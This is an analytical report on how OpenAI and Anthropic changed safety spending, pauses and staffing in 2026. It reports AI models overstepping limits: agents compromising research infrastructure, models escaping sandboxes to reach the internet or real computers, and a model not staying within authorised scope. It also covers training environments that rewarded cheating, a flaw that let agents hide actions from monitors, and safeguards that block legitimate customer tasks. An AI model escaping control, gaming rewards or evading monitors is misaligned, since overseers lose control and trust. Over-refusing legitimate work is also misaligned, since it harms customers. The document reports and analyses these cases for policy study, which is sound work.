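The two percentages that developers published in 2026 measure different things. Anthropic's 6 percent is the share of its research computing power that went to safety in one week of July. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running them. If the monitored models used a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would take another 5 percent, but OpenAI didn't say what share they use. Monitoring also takes more computing power when people use the models more, so the total can double without anyone deciding that the models have become more dangerous.

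Developers have said how many people they moved to safety work in 2026, but not how many were already doing it. Anthropic was not short of cash. Its prospectus shows that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If 1 percent of that went to safety, it would be $8 billion, but the actual share is unknown.

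No leading developer is publicly known to have disclosed a safety share measured the same way before and after a rise in danger.

### Precautions in 2025

In 2025, AI developers responded most clearly to what their models could do, before any known disaster. Three companies took precautions but still released their models. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, and Google DeepMind did so with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, after that model reached an early-warning level.

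Anthropic left its filters against biological weapons off in 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone who counted the announced filters as new safety investment in 2025 would have overestimated how much protection the company was using.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by switching systems off. On 20 July 2026 it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement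 learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later said the pause did not stop all research.

OpenAI had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a long-running model from its own staff after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This resembles the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, in which a developer restricts a system while learning how dangerous it is.

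A second reason for caution arose on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI announced the two-week training pause on 18 August, many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI described the cost of the security work as "great" but gave no figure.

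OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the secure systems first. That was sensible, but it would inflate any measurement of safety's share of computing power taken during the pause. If safety normally uses 5 of every 100 units and a pause stops 45 units of other work, safety's share rises from 5 to 9 percent even though the company spends nothing extra on it.

The largest run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to be rated so highly. Two days later it began releasing Astra, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The release began 27 days after OpenAI's first public warning about Astra.

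In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. The share that got through fell by almost four fifths. Such results can show whether safety work is still effective on stronger models, but OpenAI didn't say how much more it had spent on Astra. The company warned that the new safeguards might slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

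The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

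OpenAI also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had planned to release it in October, but that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had called the previous Astra its most aligned model weeks earlier, so its progress on alignment did not carry over fully to the next model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back to meet its safety standards.

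Some of the extra safety spending continued after the pauses ended. Before the summer, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal use of frontier models and on their main training runs. By November it covered most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involved tools. OpenAI also began to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next stage. The wider monitoring almost certainly costs more, though nobody outside the company knows how much more.

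Its cost also doesn't show how well it works. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

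OpenAI kept launching products while it restricted other systems in the same field. Its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, on 5 November and Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November.

### Anthropic's transfers and delays

Anthropic made its first large transfer of staff before it knew about its incidents. In early April 2026, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older controls couldn't handle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers then moved to security, reliability and privacy, researchers rotated out of model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing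 most new features.

Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer, so the increase was at least partly temporary. The number of people working on security probably rose in April and fell by July, even though the models had not become less capable.

Also in April, Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month. These are the tasks and scoring systems from which models learn, and the company had been creating them faster than it could check them. It found faults, such as tasks that rewarded cheating, in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. It removed the faulty ones and put them back only after fixing them. More money alone would not have sped up the checking quickly, because a person had to judge each environment that the automatic checks flagged.

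Anthropic then tested whether such work matters by training a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. None of the company's released models that it tested misbehaved to the same degree. This is rare evidence that a specific kind of safety work reduces a dangerous behaviour, though it comes from the developer's own simulations and does not estimate the risk of catastrophe.

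On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers in three incidents during security tests. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's accident prompted the check, and Anthropic could not respond to its own incidents until it had looked for them.

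Anthropic then paused outside testers' hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, with a new system that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Some high-risk environments still needed human review. In September, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it had added tests for it and expanded its alignment training.

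Two companies' responses can be more similar than their use of the word "pause" suggests. On 19 August, while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. But 12 days later, Anthropic said it had paused training environments for several weeks. Both reports can be accurate if Anthropic meant that it would not stop training altogether.

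In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". The report covered the period up to 15 July, before the company discovered its incidents, so the incidents can't explain the higher rating. In the months before, Anthropic had moved staff to security and repaired its training environments, so its safety work increased along with its own estimate of the remaining risk.

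At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models stronger to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

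### The White House accord

Google and Meta have given less detail than OpenAI and Anthropic about how they redirected resources in 2026. Both signed the year's main voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to NDTV Profit, the accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. A company that already had good controls could comply without spending much more, so signing is weak evidence about its safety budget.

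OpenAI mentioned the accord when it let outside assessors into the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that they would get much less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. Apollo, for example, is sending six people for four months, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports.

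### Which models the responses fit

The table sorts the main responses of 2026 by type. Reallocation means moving existing staff or chips to safety work, which a company can do without increasing its total spending.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers | Reallocation |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to training environments for about a month | Delay |
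| July and August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest run until 28 August | Delay |
| August onwards | OpenAI | Extended monitoring to more uses of its models | More spending |
| August | Anthropic | Paused hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Delay |
| September | OpenAI | Limited access to Astra's hacking abilities | Less deployment |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and internal use of frontier models | Delay |
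| Autumn | OpenAI | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Less deployment |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Delay |
| November | Anthropic | Moved more than 100 technical staff | Reallocation |

Most of the entries in the table are delays or reallocations, whereas the simplest models describe a developer that buys more safety work as danger grows. A company can stop a training run in a day, but hiring and training a security team takes months. Companies rarely announce that they learned of a danger and did nothing, so the table leaves out those cases and can't show how often developers respond.

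OpenAI's handling of Astra and its successor looks most like that of a developer with a risk ceiling. The company delayed Astra until it judged the safeguards good enough, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when that model fell short. A developer that balanced the cost of safety against its expected losses might have released both with somewhat different safeguards. But an outsider can't easily tell which kind of developer OpenAI is, because the company sets its own ceiling.

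Most of the flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own systems posed dangers that the companies could reduce by isolating a test environment, repairing a faulty task or adding a monitor. Almost every model of a single developer predicts more safety work when a danger can be reduced, so these responses don't show whether the companies are risk-neutral or risk-averse.

These cases show whether the resources came from customers or from capability research, the two sources in Gan's model. In April, Anthropic took them from both, as product engineers stopped building features and researchers left model training. In November, the staff came from capability work. OpenAI's pauses delayed its research, while Astra's overcautious safeguards inconvenienced its customers.

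Tan's model makes it hard to explain why a developer would delay alone, because a rival would immediately take advantage of any restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a delay is possible because a leader that slows down for a while may lose only a little. The delays were short compared with the time it takes to develop a model, and OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. The delays show that competition doesn't rule out restraint, but not that a developer would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

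None of the 2026 incidents was a catastrophe. A break-in at another company leads to lawsuits, lost customers and attention from regulators. A leading developer has enough money to cover the resulting losses, so even a purely self-interested one has good reason to prevent such accidents. Stronger isolation and monitoring may also make a catastrophe less likely, but the companies could have paid for them just to prevent smaller accidents.

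### Why the cause is hard to establish

Outside pressure on developers grew at the same time as the danger. The Hugging Face attack brought press coverage and questions from Congress. In November, California sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Observers disagree about how much this pressure mattered. ITPro concluded that politics had forced OpenAI to let in the outside assessors, whereas Mowshowitz wrote that nobody was forcing it to do anything.

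Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A safety programme can reassure investors who fear an expensive accident but worry those who want fast growth. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down how much it would pay for safety. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its growth had slowed in the third quarter, which may have made a delay less expensive than during a boom.

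When a developer's revenue is growing, it is hard to tell whether a rising safety budget is a response to higher risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power from December. If Anthropic kept safety's share of computing power constant at 2 percent, the new computing power would add about $62 million a month to the safety budget, even though the company hadn't decided to give safety a higher priority.

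The date of a news report can also mislead researchers about why a developer acted. Anthropic began moving 150 engineers more than three months before it discovered the July incidents. Most teams had already met their criteria for going back when ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as news, following the company's post of 31 August. A researcher who relied on that report would wrongly conclude that the incidents caused the move.

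The April transfer is better evidence that Anthropic was responding to danger itself, because it came before the summer's lawsuits and headlines, when the company had mainly learned that its models were becoming more capable. But Anthropic published this account in August, when it had reason to show that it had been careful all along.

Each company also restricted some kinds of work more than others. OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra and to models built for hacking, and let some other work continue. Anthropic kept its riskiest training environments closed after most of the others had reopened. Bad publicity could explain why a company paused something, but concern about the danger of each kind of work better explains why the restrictions differed.

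Comparing companies would be harder. The carcinogen study had unexposed firms to compare with, but OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 also affected its best-documented rival, Anthropic, which then searched its own records. Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers a week that ended three days before that search began, so it is a useful baseline. If Anthropic published the same measure for later weeks, along with its total computing power, outsiders could at least see whether the share and amount used for safety had changed.
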